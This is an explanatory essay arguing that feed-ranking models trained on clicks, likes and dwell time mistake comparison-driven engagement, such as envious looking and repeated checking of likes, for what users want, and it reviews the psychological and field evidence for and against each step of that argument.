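# Why engagement driven by social comparison misleads AI systems about what users want

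## The argument and the terms it uses

Social media apps rank posts by predicting what each user will do with them, based on what the user has clicked on, liked, watched or gone back to. Some of that behaviour comes from social comparison, which means judging oneself against other people. Someone may stare at a post out of envy, or reopen an app to see how they compare with their friends, without wanting to see more posts like these. A system that treats the staring as interest will show them more.

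In an invented example, a thirty-four-year-old woman is scrolling on the train home when she sees a post from a former classmate who has just been promoted. She looks at it for twenty seconds without pressing like, then opens his profile and scrolls back through about a year of posts. She puts the phone away feeling worse than when she took it out. The next day, her feed has more posts of that kind near the top, including posts about someone's new job, someone's funding round, and another old classmate's house.

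The app's record of that minute contains only the twenty seconds she kept the post on screen, her visit to the profile and her scrolling. These are engagement signals, logged actions that a system uses as evidence of interest. The twenty seconds are her dwell time, which, unlike a like, people produce without meaning to. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026), a recent statement of the argument, lists clicks, likes, shares and dwell time as the usual stand-ins for what people want.

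A ranking model learns from such records to predict how likely a user is to click on, like, share or linger over each post the app could show next. The app orders the feed by those predictions. After the train ride, the model scores posts about the careers of people she used to know somewhat higher for her than before. Nobody at the company decided that she should see posts about promotions, and the record doesn't include how she felt.

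In economics, a revealed preference is what a person seems to want, judging by what they choose or do. By that measure, the woman prefers posts about other people's promotions. Her reflective preference is what she would endorse wanting after thinking about it with adequate information, including that such posts leave her low and that lingering on them brings more. The case does not establish what that preference is. She might want the posts gone, or she might say that the news stung but she would rather know, because the classmate works in her field and she has been wondering whether to ask for more money. Feeling worse is a reason to suspect that the two preferences differ, but it does not prove that they do.

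### Why people compare, and with whom

The standard account of social comparison comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger, who proposed in 1954 that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. Mistakes about either can do them harm, so they check against facts where they can and compare themselves with other people where they can't. Someone who writes poems has little to go on except what others think of them. A runner has a stopwatch, but still has to compare times with other runners to learn how good a time is. A career lies somewhere between the two, since a 34-year-old can't judge from her salary and job title alone whether she is doing well.

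According to the theory, as the encyclopedia article *Social Comparison Processes* describes it, people feel the drive more strongly when the ability matters to them, when it bears on something they are about to do, and when they feel drawn to the group they are comparing themselves with.

A comparison is upward when a person judges the other to be better off, and downward when they judge the other to be worse off. Festinger thought people feel a pull upward when they compare abilities, because the culture prizes doing better and better, though usually only toward people slightly ahead of them. He saw no such pull for opinions. Many everyday comparisons don't involve rank. *Agency and Communion in Social Comparison* (2020) cites naturalistic studies in which about half of spontaneous comparisons ranked people, as in "you ran faster than I did", while the other half concerned how alike or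 different two people were, for example in their religious beliefs. The worry about feeds is mostly about comparisons of rank, especially upward ones.

Festinger's point about similar others explains why a classmate's news hurts. Comparing oneself with someone very different gives a vague and unstable sense of where one stands, so people tend to choose someone close to their own level. The woman would learn almost nothing about herself from news of a new chief executive at some multinational. In 1977 the psychologists Goethals and Darley noticed a problem with this account. If people compare themselves with someone to find out how that person is doing, they can't choose that person for doing about equally well. Goethals and Darley proposed that people instead choose others who *ought* to be close to their level because they share a relevant background, such as the same training or the same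 start. This also partly explains why the news hurts. A person who falls short of someone with obvious advantages can attribute the gap to those advantages, but that excuse is weaker when the other person is a former classmate.

A person's reference group is the people they compare themselves with, and a different group can lead them to a different judgment. *Social Comparison Processes* reports research on women who earned less than men and did not necessarily see this as unfair, apparently because they compared their pay with that of other women. People do not always choose their reference group deliberately. Writing about offline social networks in 1987, Gartrell asked whether people seek out comparisons or accept whichever ones their network provides. A ranked feed makes that question more important, because the ranking affects whose news people see.

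Later researchers added other motives to Festinger's wish for accuracy, among them self-improvement and the protection of self-esteem. The people someone looks at can therefore differ from the people they rate themselves against. *Social Comparison Activity Under Threat* (1989) argues that certain groups under threat prefer to evaluate themselves against people who are worse off, while wanting information about, and contact with, people who are better off. The same individuals do both under the same circumstances. A ranking model has a record of whom users look at, but not of whom they rate themselves against.

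### Envy and status-checking

Envy is the pain of an upward comparison, which means comparing oneself with someone better off. It is stronger towards people who started out similar. In *Envy and Its Consequences*, Van de Ven (2016) gives the example of a friend who wins a prestigious prize, and says people compare themselves with her more easily if she graduated in the same field as they did. He also reports that people feel more envious the more they think "it could have been me".

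Benign envy makes a person want to close the gap by raising themselves, while malicious envy makes them want to see the other person brought down. In *Leveling Up and Down* (2009), Van de Ven, Zeelenberg and Pieters tested whether these are separate experiences. Dutch has a word for each, *benijden* and *afgunst*, so they asked 160 students at Tilburg University to recall a strong experience of benign envy, malicious envy, admiration or resentment, and to rate what they had felt, wanted and done on a scale from 0 to 8. Students who recalled malicious envy had hoped more strongly that the other person would fail (6.0 on average, against 3.9 for benign envy) and had talked negatively about them more (6.4 against 3.5). Those who recalled benign envy had wanted more strongly to improve their own position. Both kinds of envy were frustrating, with average ratings of 7.8 for malicious envy and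 6.5 for benign envy, compared with 1.7 for admiration.

The students also rated how much they had wanted to be near the other person, and benign envy (6.4) scored close to admiration (7.1). So two people can feel very differently about a successful friend and both want to stay close. The study relied on students' memories of intense episodes and did not measure anything they did online, so it can only suggest what might motivate a profile visit.

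Which kind of envy a person feels depends on how they see the situation. In two later studies, reported in *Appraisal patterns of envy and related emotions*, van de Ven, Zeelenberg and Pieters varied whether the other person's advantage seemed deserved and how much control people seemed to have over the situation. Both changes affected which kind of envy people felt, but not how strong it was. The woman is more likely to feel benign envy if the classmate earned his promotion and she thinks she could get one too, and malicious envy if his uncle sits on the board.

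Some psychologists do not accept the division. *#Blessed*, a study of envy on Instagram, describes their view that envy is a single painful and hostile emotion that can have good or bad results. It also reports that measures of the two kinds correlate only weakly (from −0.07 to 0.32), which favours the division. However, *The double-edged sword effect of social comparison orientation on college students' creativity* found that students with a stronger tendency to compare themselves reported more of each kind, so the same people may be prone to both. The dispute matters little to the argument about feeds, because on either view envy hurts and moves people to act.

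Comparison can also produce behaviour with no envy in it. Status-checking is looking repeatedly at other people's profiles, counts or news, or at reactions to one's own posts, to learn where one stands. The woman is status-checking if she returns to the classmate's profile on Thursday to see whether he has announced anything else, or if she posts some news of her own and reopens the app four times in an hour to count the likes. Research on Facebook uses a related term, "Facebook surveillance". *Envy, Social Comparison, and Depression on Social Networking Sites* (Carraturo, Di Perna and colleagues, 2023), a review of nine studies, describes one in which more frequent surveillance was associated with more depression when it triggered envy and with slightly less when it did not. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat all checking as distress.

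Comparison content means posts that prompt viewers to measure themselves against others, such as posts about bodies, wealth, careers or popularity. Comparison-driven engagement is engagement that occurs *because* an item prompted a comparison. The two don't always coincide. A colleague might stop on the same promotion post because the photograph is funny, and a picture of somebody's kitchen can set off a comparison that the person who posted it never thought of.

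### The four claims

In these terms the argument comes down to four claims.

1. Comparison raises engagement. People look longer at items that prompt a comparison, click on them more and come back to them more often than they otherwise would.
2. People do not endorse much of that engagement when they think about it.
3. A system trained only on engagement signals cannot tell the part people endorse from the part they do not, and so it promotes comparison content.
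4. The promoted content produces more of the same behaviour, from which the system then learns again. This makes a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's output changes the behaviour that later trains it.

Each claim needs different evidence. To test whether comparison holds attention, an experimenter can vary whether a post invites comparison and time how long people look. To learn whether people endorse that looking, researchers have to ask them, with some care about when and how. To show that ranking by engagement promotes such posts, they have to compare a feed ranked by engagement with one ranked another way. The feedback loop between exposure and behaviour is the hardest to establish, because the two will also be correlated if a feed simply matches what someone already looks at. Establishing it takes observation over time, and preferably a change in exposure that the user's own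 behaviour did not cause.

The claims can fail separately, with different results. If comparison holds attention no better than anything else, ranking by engagement will not especially favour it. If people endorse nearly all of their envious looking, a feed full of other people's promotions is giving them what they want, even if it makes them unhappy. If the system promotes comparison content but behaviour does not change in response, users still keep getting something they would rather not have, but the problem does not reinforce itself. The argument also depends on how much "much" means. A ranking model that treats every long look as a wish for more makes a small error if people disown one envious look in twenty, and a serious one if they disown half.

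The argument does not require comparison to be harmful in general. Van de Ven's review describes students who felt benign envy towards another student and then planned to study more and worked longer at puzzles. It also describes long-distance runners whose benign envy was associated with harder goals and faster races. In one study that Carraturo and colleagues reviewed, upward comparison with a close friend was associated more with feelings such as inspiration and optimism than with envy and related feelings, although the researchers suspected that some participants had felt pressure to sound pleased. The argument also does not imply that engagement is generally unwanted. Most of what the woman opened on the train may have been what she would have chosen on reflection, in which case a model that learned from those clicks served her well.

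The argument does not depend on bad intentions either. Lerman describes the mismatch as "functional, not intended", meaning that the system works as designed and the problem is the signals it optimises. An engineer who sincerely wanted to show people what they like, and measured liking by dwell time, could build the feed that the woman opened the next day.

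## How comparison leads to clicks, long looks and repeated checking

Comparison could raise engagement by affecting how long people look at something, whom they look up, or how often they come back. The evidence is much better for looking people up than for looking longer, and most of it comes from outside social media feeds.

### Attention to thinner bodies

A woman who is unhappy with her body has a reason to compare herself with thinner women. If comparison holds attention, she should look at them for longer than a woman who is content with her body. Psychologists have tested this many times, with mixed results. In *Is body dissatisfaction related to an attentional bias towards low weight bodies*, House, Graham and colleagues (2022) reviewed 34 studies of 2,857 women, none recruited as patients. They found some evidence that more dissatisfied women looked more at low-weight bodies in studies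 that tracked gaze, but no such link in studies that recorded brain activity or timed reactions. In the dot probe, one of the reaction-time methods, two pictures appear side by side and a dot then replaces one of them. People tend to respond to the dot faster if they were already attending to that side.

Gaze tracking over several seconds is more relevant to feeds than reaction times are, because it is closer to an app's record of dwell time. Reaction times mostly show where attention goes in the first moments. In *Female body dissatisfaction and attentional bias* (2020), for instance, underweight and overweight bodies neither captured participants' attention as they searched a display nor kept them from moving on. People might still look at such bodies for longer when they have no task to finish.

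The gaze results are not secure either. In 2018, Stephen and colleagues reported that women who were more dissatisfied with their bodies looked longer at lower-weight bodies, a medium-sized effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.37. Crisp, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *No association between body dissatisfaction and attentional bias towards lower-weight bodies*, tried to repeat that finding with more realistic pictures, a standard questionnaire and an analysis registered in advance. They showed women pairs of photographs of the same body with the face blurred, one altered to look thinner and the other heavier. A camera tracked the women's eyes during the six seconds each pair was on screen. The analysis included 57 women, enough to detect an effect of the size Stephen and colleagues had reported.

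Crisp and colleagues found that women who were more dissatisfied with their bodies looked slightly *less* at the thinner body, and that difference almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age and body mass index. Even at the top of the adjusted confidence interval, a woman one standard deviation more dissatisfied than average would have looked at the thinner body only about a tenth of a second longer in each six-second trial. As a group, the women looked at the thinner bodies about a fifth of a second longer than at the heavier ones, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.09).

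An effect might exist only among people with severe dissatisfaction. Crisp and colleagues excluded women who reported an eating disorder, but cite research in which women with bulimia or binge eating disorder looked longer at low-weight bodies and found it harder to look away. They caution that many eye-tracking studies of patients are small and of poor quality, and that publication bias may have inflated the earlier gaze results in women without a diagnosis.

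Where researchers do find longer looks, upward comparison may not be the reason. *Greater body appreciation moderates the association between maladaptive attentional biases* reports that women dissatisfied with their bodies gazed longer at words related to both thinness and fatness. The subject of weight may hold their attention, rather than comparison with thinner people. The direction of cause is also uncertain. As *Body Dissatisfaction and Body-Related Attentional Bias* explains, dissatisfaction may lead people to attend to bodies, or attending to bodies may make them dissatisfied.

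These experiments also differ from a feed, where dwell time depends on when the user scrolls on. The pictures in the Crisp study stayed up for six seconds whatever the woman did, so the study measured how she divided her attention between two bodies, but not when she would have scrolled on. All of this research is about bodies, and news of a classmate's promotion might hold attention more strongly or less.

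### Looking up other people's incomes

The Norwegian tax records are better evidence, because people had to seek them out. In 2001 the records became easy to search online, and anyone could check what a neighbour, colleague or former classmate earned. For years, people had no way of knowing that someone had looked them up.

Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, treated the change as a natural experiment, meaning one that researchers did not arrange but can study as if they had. Using survey data from many years before and after the change (1985 to 2013), he estimated that greater transparency widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29 percent and the life satisfaction gap by 21 percent.

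Those percentages are relative to the gap that already existed. The gap could have widened because poorer people became less happy, richer people became happier, or both. The figures also compare richer and poorer Norwegians, not people who searched and people who did not, so they do not show that anyone regretted looking. They do suggest that information about other people's incomes can change how content people are with their own lives, as one would expect if people use it to compare themselves.

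*Public disclosure of tax information* (2022) analyses about one million of these searches from 2014 and 2015, in a country of roughly five million people. About a quarter were within a household or workplace that the researchers could identify. Most searchers looked up people similar to themselves, as Festinger would have expected. Young people on low incomes also looked up older, successful people and celebrities.

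Discouraging evasion is one official reason for publishing tax records, so some searchers might have been checking on suspected cheats. If people took a search as a warning, they should have reported more income after discovering that someone had looked them up. The researchers compared the timing of searches and tax returns and found no evidence of this. They conclude that social comparison motivated most of the searches. The test of tax returns alone could not establish that, since people can ignore a warning. The choice of targets also supports their conclusion, but nosiness would lead to much the same choices, and the records cannot distinguish people who wanted to know where they stood from people who enjoyed knowing what others earned.

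By the time of those searches, the rules had changed so that people could see who had searched for them, and the number of searches fell sharply. Evidently, many people had wanted the information only if they could get it unseen. How much people compare themselves with others therefore depends on whether anyone can see them doing it. They were not necessarily wrong to want the information, and they might not have disowned the wish on reflection, just as people who weigh themselves in private still want to know their weight.

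Profile visits on most social apps resemble the earlier, anonymous system. Instagram and Facebook do not tell people who has opened their profile, although LinkedIn does by default. The woman on the train could read a year of her classmate's posts without him knowing. It also took her less effort than it took the Norwegians, because the app had shown her his name. The tax records show that people seek out comparisons even without a ranking model to prompt them, but not how much more they do so when an app prompts them.

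### Likes and the timing of posts

People can also compare themselves through the reactions to their own posts. A like is a small social reward, and when like counts are visible, people can compare theirs with their friends'. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) asked whether people respond to likes as rats respond to food. A rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever that delivers food, presses the lever faster when food comes at a higher average rate, because it misses more food by waiting.

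The researchers applied the same idea to the time between posts. They had more than a million posts by 4,168 users of Instagram and of three forums, on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. In their model, a user judges each post by this sum:

$$\delta = R - \frac{C}{\tau} - \bar{R}\,\tau$$

Here $R$ is the number of likes the post received and $\tau$ is the wait between posts. $C$ is how much effort posting takes for that user, and dividing it by the wait makes the effort count for more when posts come in quick succession. $\bar{R}$ is the user's running estimate of the average reward after subtracting effort, so $\bar{R}\tau$ represents the likes forgone by waiting. $\delta$ is positive when a post did better than the user expected and negative when it did worse.

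Shorter waits take more effort, while longer ones mean more missed likes. For a given number of likes, the sum of effort and missed likes is smallest when the wait is $\tau = \sqrt{C/\bar{R}}$. Suppose $C$ is 4 and the average reward $\bar{R}$ is 1, with waits in days. Waiting two days is best, with 2 units of effort and 2 of missed likes, for a total of 4. The total is 5 if the wait is one day (4 of effort and 1 of missed likes) or four days (1 of effort and 4 of missed likes). If the average reward rises to 4, the best wait drops to one day.

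People don't do this arithmetic. In the model, they learn how long to wait by trial and error. After each post, they move their estimate of the average reward up or down in proportion to $\delta$. They also adjust their usual wait, shortening it if waiting longer than last time led to a disappointing result and lengthening it if the result was good.

For about 70 percent of the Instagram users, this model fitted the timing of posts better than one in which people post at a steady rate whatever the response. Instagram users waited about 18 percent less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when their average reward was high rather than low. On the forums, waits were 8 to 18 percent shorter. Because popular users might post more often for other reasons, Lindström and colleagues then ran an experiment. They invited 176 people to post memes during a 25-minute session and set the number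 of likes each post appeared to receive, at 0 to 9 in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11 percent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

So likes do affect behaviour, but it is less clear that comparison has much to do with it, since people may enjoy approval without wondering who got more. The researchers describe the forum data as preliminary support for a role for comparison. People may judge a post's success against the number of likes others get, so twenty likes would please someone whose friends usually get ten and disappoint someone whose friends usually get fifty. However, the forum data were correlational, and the experiment did not vary how many likes other people received.

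Habit explains some of the behaviour too. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, tested seven models of posting against the records of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined learning from likes with a tendency to keep posting at the same rate, and they fitted the data better than the Lindström model. More frequent posters relied more on habit, but this relationship accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation between users. The researchers found no relationship between wellbeing and how people learned from likes.

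A habit can outlast the reward that started it and persist even when it conflicts with a person's goals. Someone who began posting to keep up with friends may still post every evening long after she stopped caring how they were doing. Her activity looks the same in the app's records, but comparison no longer explains it.

### Checking again and again

Both models are about when people post, and don't cover repeated checking, like that of the woman who reopens the app four times in an hour to count her likes. The closest evidence is earlier research, cited by Lindström and colleagues, in which people became more active on social media after posting, perhaps because they expected a response.

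One common explanation for repeated checking is that likes arrive irregularly. Because they can come at any time, any check might find new ones, and finding none is little evidence about the next check. Turner and colleagues suggest that irregular rewards, along with endless feeds, might make people rely more on habit. Neither they nor the Lindström team tested this. In the Lindström experiment, the number of likes varied at random in both halves of the session, so the difference in posting came from the average number of likes and can't show how much irregularity adds to the effect.

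Another explanation is that checking brings relief. A person who is worried about how people are reacting to her post opens the app, sees that a few friends have liked it, and feels better. The relief makes her more likely to check the next time she worries. But it doesn't last, because the count could have changed since she looked, or somebody else could have posted something that did better. Psychologists describe a similar cycle in people who repeatedly check that they have locked the front door. If so, she might check many times a day without enjoying any of it, and her visits would be poor evidence that she likes using the app. This is a plausible explanation of status-checking, but the posting studies do not test it.

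Some of Facebook's own researchers had similar suspicions. In autumn 2018, they proposed a public audit of features that might "promote frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors", according to court filings released in 2026 and reported by the CNN journalist Duffy in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show*. These included autoplaying videos, notifications about like counts, and endless scrolling. The researchers thought such features might leave some people feeling dependent on checking Facebook and unable to control it.

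The researchers wrote that the platform should promote frequent behaviour only where it also gave people real value, which is close to the distinction between what people do and what they would endorse. A related document said that teams should consider trade-offs, including a loss of engagement, so someone at the company evidently thought that some of its engagement might depend on these features.

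Facebook never carried out the audit, so the proposal is evidence only of what its researchers suspected, not of what the features do. A spokesperson for Meta, as the company is now called, told Duffy that it had done other research on the subject, which led to changes such as parental controls and default safety settings for teenagers. In 2019 the company published a survey of 20,000 users. It found that about 3 percent of those in the United States had problematic use, which meant feeling a lack of control over their use and having trouble with sleep, work or relationships because of it. That definition leaves out people who check their likes more often than they want to but have no such trouble.

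The proposal also contains little about comparison in particular. A notification that twelve people have liked someone's post is directly relevant to that person's social standing, but a video that starts by itself can keep someone watching whether or not it shows anything to envy.

### When envy drives people away

A painful comparison can make people want to leave a site, although we have assumed so far that it keeps them engaged. Of the studies that Carraturo and colleagues reviewed, only one, by Park and colleagues, examined how comparison and the emotions it provokes relate to what people do online. The more participants felt a group of emotions that included envy and depression, the more likely they were to say they intended to stop using the site (β = 0.39, a moderate association).

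They were also more likely to post malicious comments (β = 0.43) and, to the researchers' surprise, slightly more likely to post positive ones (β = 0.14). The researchers thought the positive comments might be a way of hiding resentment. The same unpleasant feelings were associated with both more activity and a stronger wish to quit. An app that counted comments would have recorded these people as engaged until they left.

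The study is a limited test of whether people leave, because it measured only their intentions, and many people who intend to quit an app keep using it. It also treated envy and depression as parts of one construct and measured each with a single question, so its results don't isolate the effect of envy. People can also take milder steps, such as muting a friend, unfollowing them or scrolling past their posts quickly. Crisp and colleagues raise the similar possibility that some women dissatisfied with their bodies may look away from thinner ones to protect themselves, but their result was too weak to support it.

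The order of cause and effect is also unclear. In a study by Scherr and colleagues, also in the review, depression predicted later increases in envy and in Facebook surveillance. The effects were small, and the researchers did not find that envy or surveillance led to later depression. If low mood leads people to check on others, some of the association between envy and checking may come from that mood rather than from anything in the feed. The order is also unclear in a Facebook survey that links comparison with time spent on the site, because comparing might lead people to stay longer, and staying longer gives them more chances to compare.

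### When to expect more engagement and when to expect less

These findings suggest that comparison should raise engagement when it leaves the person with a question that the app can answer. The woman on the train sees that her classmate has been promoted and wants to know how he did it, how long it took and whether he had help. His profile may tell her. Her urge to look should be stronger because he is similar to her and cannot see her looking, as the Norwegian searches suggest. It should be stronger still if she thinks she could close the gap, since benign envy made people want to stay close to the person they envied. People are likely to keep checking likes for as long as the count can still change.

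Comparison should lower engagement when people already know how they compare and dislike the answer. If the woman knows she will never have the house, the tenth photograph of its kitchen gives her nothing to find out, so she may scroll past it, mute the owner or delete the app. Engagement should also fall when people can see who visits their profiles, whatever the visitor feels about them.

The same person may spend longer on the app tonight because of a comparison and leave it in the spring because of fifty more. A ranking model that learns only from what people do in the few minutes after seeing a post would pick up the first effect and miss the second. Companies can also track whether people still use the app months later, but by then it is hard to tell which posts drove them away.

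These are predictions, and none of the studies described here isolates the effect of comparison on clicks or dwell time. Crisp and colleagues fixed how long each picture stayed on screen. The Norwegian researchers had a record of real searches but did not control who compared themselves with others. Lindström and colleagues assigned people to receive more or fewer likes at a given time and measured how soon they posted again. Park and colleagues asked people what they intended to do.

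A cleaner experiment would let people scroll freely through a feed and change only whether a post invites comparison. The experimenters could show every participant news of a former classmate's promotion, with the job in the participant's own field for some and in a field of no interest to them for others. Comparing reactions to a classmate and a stranger would not be enough, because people look at classmates for other reasons, including liking them. The experimenters would record how long each group kept the post on screen, how many people opened the classmate's profile and how many came back to it the next day. They would also need to ask whether participants had compared themselves with the classmate, since people may find news about their own field useful for reasons unrelated to their standing.

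## What people say afterwards about the comparison content they looked at

Someone can feel worse after seeing a post and still be glad to have seen it, so evidence that comparison hurts is not enough to support the second claim, that people do not endorse much of their comparison-driven engagement. *Social Comparison and Facebook* (2020), by Facebook researchers Burke, Cheng and de Gant, is the most direct attempt to ask people about this.

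In November 2018, researchers surveyed 37,729 Facebook users in 18 countries, recruited through an ad on the site. They matched each person's answers to a log of their Facebook activity over the previous four weeks. In four of the questions, respondents rated how often they watched others to decide how to act, compared accomplishments, thought about how they came across, and felt worse about themselves after a comparison. The average answer fell about halfway between "rarely" and "sometimes". By this measure, 41 percent of users compared themselves rarely or never, and 7.5 percent did so often or always.

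People who compared themselves with others more used Facebook only slightly differently. Among people of the same age, gender and country with equally many friends, someone whose time on the site was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above average scored only 0.02 standard deviations higher on comparison. Someone who spent a similarly above-average share of that time on profiles scored 0.04 higher. Having more friends (0.10) and seeing more positive posts (0.09) were more strongly associated with comparison. The differences between countries were much larger, with people in Mexico scoring about half a standard deviation lower than people in the United States.

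So a company could not identify the people who compare themselves most by looking for its heaviest users. But these figures describe differences between users, so they can't show whether a comparison keeps someone looking at a particular post. They also don't show the direction of cause, which Burke and colleagues think probably runs both ways.

### Posts people wished they had not seen

The survey then asked people whether, in the past two weeks, they had seen a Facebook post that made them feel worse about their own life in comparison. About a fifth said yes. Those people then said how much worse they had felt, for how long, how happy they were for the person who posted it, and whether they wished they hadn't seen it.

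Of those who recalled such a post, 29 percent had felt "quite a bit" or "a great deal" worse. The feeling passed within half an hour for 34 percent and lasted a day or more for 37 percent. Thirty-one percent felt very or extremely happy for the person who posted. How happy people felt for that person was almost unrelated to how much worse they felt about themselves (a correlation of −0.06).

Forty-five percent of respondents wished they hadn't seen the post. This is close to a direct measure of endorsement, because the researchers asked about it separately from how the post made people feel. Nearly all respondents had felt worse, so if feeling worse were the same as not endorsing the post, the figure would have been near 100 percent.

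Even at 45 percent, a ranking model that treated every look at such a post as a wish for more would be wrong nearly half the time, if people looked equally long at the posts they regretted and the posts they did not. We don't know whether they did. The researchers did not identify the posts people had in mind, so they cannot use the logs to tell whether someone looked at a regretted post for twenty seconds or scrolled past it in one. The claim is about engagement, but the survey measured only regret at having seen something.

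The 45 percent also applies only to posts that hurt enough for people to remember them up to two weeks later. It leaves out comparisons that people found encouraging or forgot by the next day, which they presumably regret less often. About 9 percent of all users (45 percent of 20 percent) recalled a comparison post they would rather not have seen. That figure may be too high because people tend to remember bad experiences better, or too low because it is unpleasant to admit that a friend's good news hurt. The survey also missed anyone who had already left Facebook because of such posts.

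The survey also lacks a baseline. Burke and colleagues did not ask about posts that had prompted no comparison, and people might wish they had not seen many of those too, such as an uncle's political rants or news of a plane crash. The survey therefore shows that people regret a good part of the comparison content that hurts, but not that they regret it more than the rest of what they see on Facebook.

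The question's wording also matters, because Burke and colleagues describe the people who answered "no" as still wanting to see the post, but some of them may not have cared either way. Not regretting one post is also different from wanting more like it. The woman on the train might be glad to know about her classmate's promotion and still not want to see three more promotions in her feed the next morning. Someone else might wish she hadn't seen the news that evening, when she was tired, but be annoyed to be the last to find out. A yes-or-no question about one post can't capture these preferences, which matter when a ranking model chooses what to show next.

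### When comparison inspires

People may not regret a painful comparison if it gave them an idea of what to do. Burke and colleagues suggest this, and in interviews they were conducting at the time, inspiration seemed to be a typical result of comparison, sometimes alongside feeling worse. A friend's hiking photographs might make someone feel lazy and also get them outdoors. The researchers thought this might partly explain why about half did not regret seeing the post. However, they did not ask survey respondents whether a post had inspired them, so it is unclear how many people this explains.

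Benign envy is unpleasant but makes people want to improve their own position. *Social Network Sites and Well-Being* (Masciantonio, Résibois and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which upward comparison improved wellbeing when it caused benign envy, which in turn led to inspiration. The paper's own experiments tested more broadly whether using social media lowers wellbeing. The researchers told people to spend ten minutes on Facebook, Instagram or Twitter, either browsing without reacting or communicating with others without browsing. A second experiment doubled the time. Psychologists often expect browsing to do more harm because they think it leads to upward comparison and envy.

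The two experiments, with 244 and 164 participants, found no significant effect of the site or of how people used it. A statistical analysis comparing the evidence for and against an effect in the first experiment mostly favoured no effect, though in places only weakly. Ten or twenty minutes may be too short for harm or benefit to build up, but the results are evidence against the idea that brief browsing reliably leaves people feeling worse.

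In the second experiment, people who had seen more positive content ended up more satisfied with their lives and had fewer negative feelings. This seems to conflict with Burke and colleagues, who found more comparison among people whose feeds were more positive. Both findings could be true if other people's good news cheers up most users but gives those prone to comparison more to measure themselves against. Neither team controlled how positive the posts were, though, so cheerful people may have cheerful friends or notice the cheerful posts.

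Whether people felt inspired also doesn't show whether they were glad to have looked. Someone might take up running because of a friend's posts and still resent the evenings she spent reading them. Someone else might get only a bad mood from reading about a former colleague's success and still want to know about it. A study of inspiration would count as evidence against the second claim only if it asked people whether they were glad to have looked.

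### How people feel after leaving

Other researchers take the app away and see what changes. Most of these experiments measure how people feel, so they can show that an app makes users unhappier, but not that users would rather be without it.

The largest study is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the United States who used the app for at least 15 minutes a day, and paid them to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 presidential election. They offered a randomly chosen 27 percent 150 dollars to stay off for six weeks, and everyone else 25 dollars to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards, both groups reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The one-week group was back on the app during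 those four weeks.

People know when they have stopped using Facebook, and those who have heard that it is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and then say that they do. This trial paid both groups to leave, so everyone had left for a while and knew the study was about leaving. These expectations should therefore have affected the two groups more equally, though the researchers could not rule out their influence.

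People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of the three feelings. That improvement would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Allcott and colleagues cite an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations from psychological interventions, more than four times as large. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations. The Instagram result looked unlikely to be chance when the researchers considered it alone (p = 0.016), but not after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested (p = 0.14).

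The Instagram improvement seemed to come mainly from women aged 18 to 24, which would make sense if comparing appearances caused the harm. But the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and none of the three questions was about comparison. Instagram users also moved all the time they saved to other smartphone apps, so the trial measured whether people felt better using those apps instead of Instagram. If those apps also prompted comparisons, the trial would have underestimated the benefit of avoiding comparisons.

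The participants were willing to leave for 25 dollars a week, so the results may not hold for people who would have wanted more money. Meta's researchers worked on the study, but the academics were unpaid, had the final say over the analysis and the text, and could publish without the company's approval.

Meta also ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020, and this one did ask about comparison (Dawn, 2025). According to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then called off further work and told staff that existing media coverage of the company had tainted the results. A staff researcher allegedly wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and others assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions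 were valid.

Project Mercury became public through a lawsuit that American school districts brought against Meta and other social media companies. The districts obtained internal documents through the suit, and their law firm, Motley Rice, quoted from them in a court filing. The firm chose passages to support its allegation that the companies hid known risks, so the filing is a poor guide to the rest of Meta's research. Meta disputes the allegation. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the research because the study's method was flawed, and that the full record would show Meta had listened to parents and made changes to protect teenagers.

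The objection about media coverage is reasonable. It is the same expectation problem that Allcott and colleagues tried to reduce, and it could affect answers about comparison as easily as answers about mood. But it would also be a reason to run a better study, which makes the decision to stop harder to defend on those grounds. *Dawn* does not report the size of the effects or the number of people in the study, so Project Mercury adds little to the much better documented trial except a suggestion that people compare themselves less when they are off Facebook, as one would expect if Facebook prompts comparisons. *Dawn* also does not report that anyone asked those people whether they were glad of the change.

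### When Facebook came to American colleges

The reverse experiment is to give people a site they didn't have before. Facebook ran this experiment by accident in 2004 and 2005, when it opened to one American college after another. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the opening dates with a long-running survey of students' health. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that had not. A nationwide rise in anxiety from some other cause should have affected both groups by a similar amount, so the comparison would cancel it out.

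Mental health got worse where Facebook arrived. According to the researchers' own summary, VoxEU's *Social media and mental health*, 13 percent of students before Facebook said that depression, anxiety or seasonal depression had harmed their academic work. Facebook's arrival raised that share by three percentage points, or nearly a quarter.

Braghieri and colleagues think that unfavourable comparison is the most likely cause. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that the effects were stronger among students who lived off campus, came from poorer backgrounds or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. These students might already have felt that they compared badly with their peers. The effects also grew the longer students had been exposed to the site. This pattern fits comparison, but feeling left out could also explain it. Students who live off campus miss more parties, and finding out about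 one afterwards can hurt because they weren't invited, even if they don't think about who is more popular.

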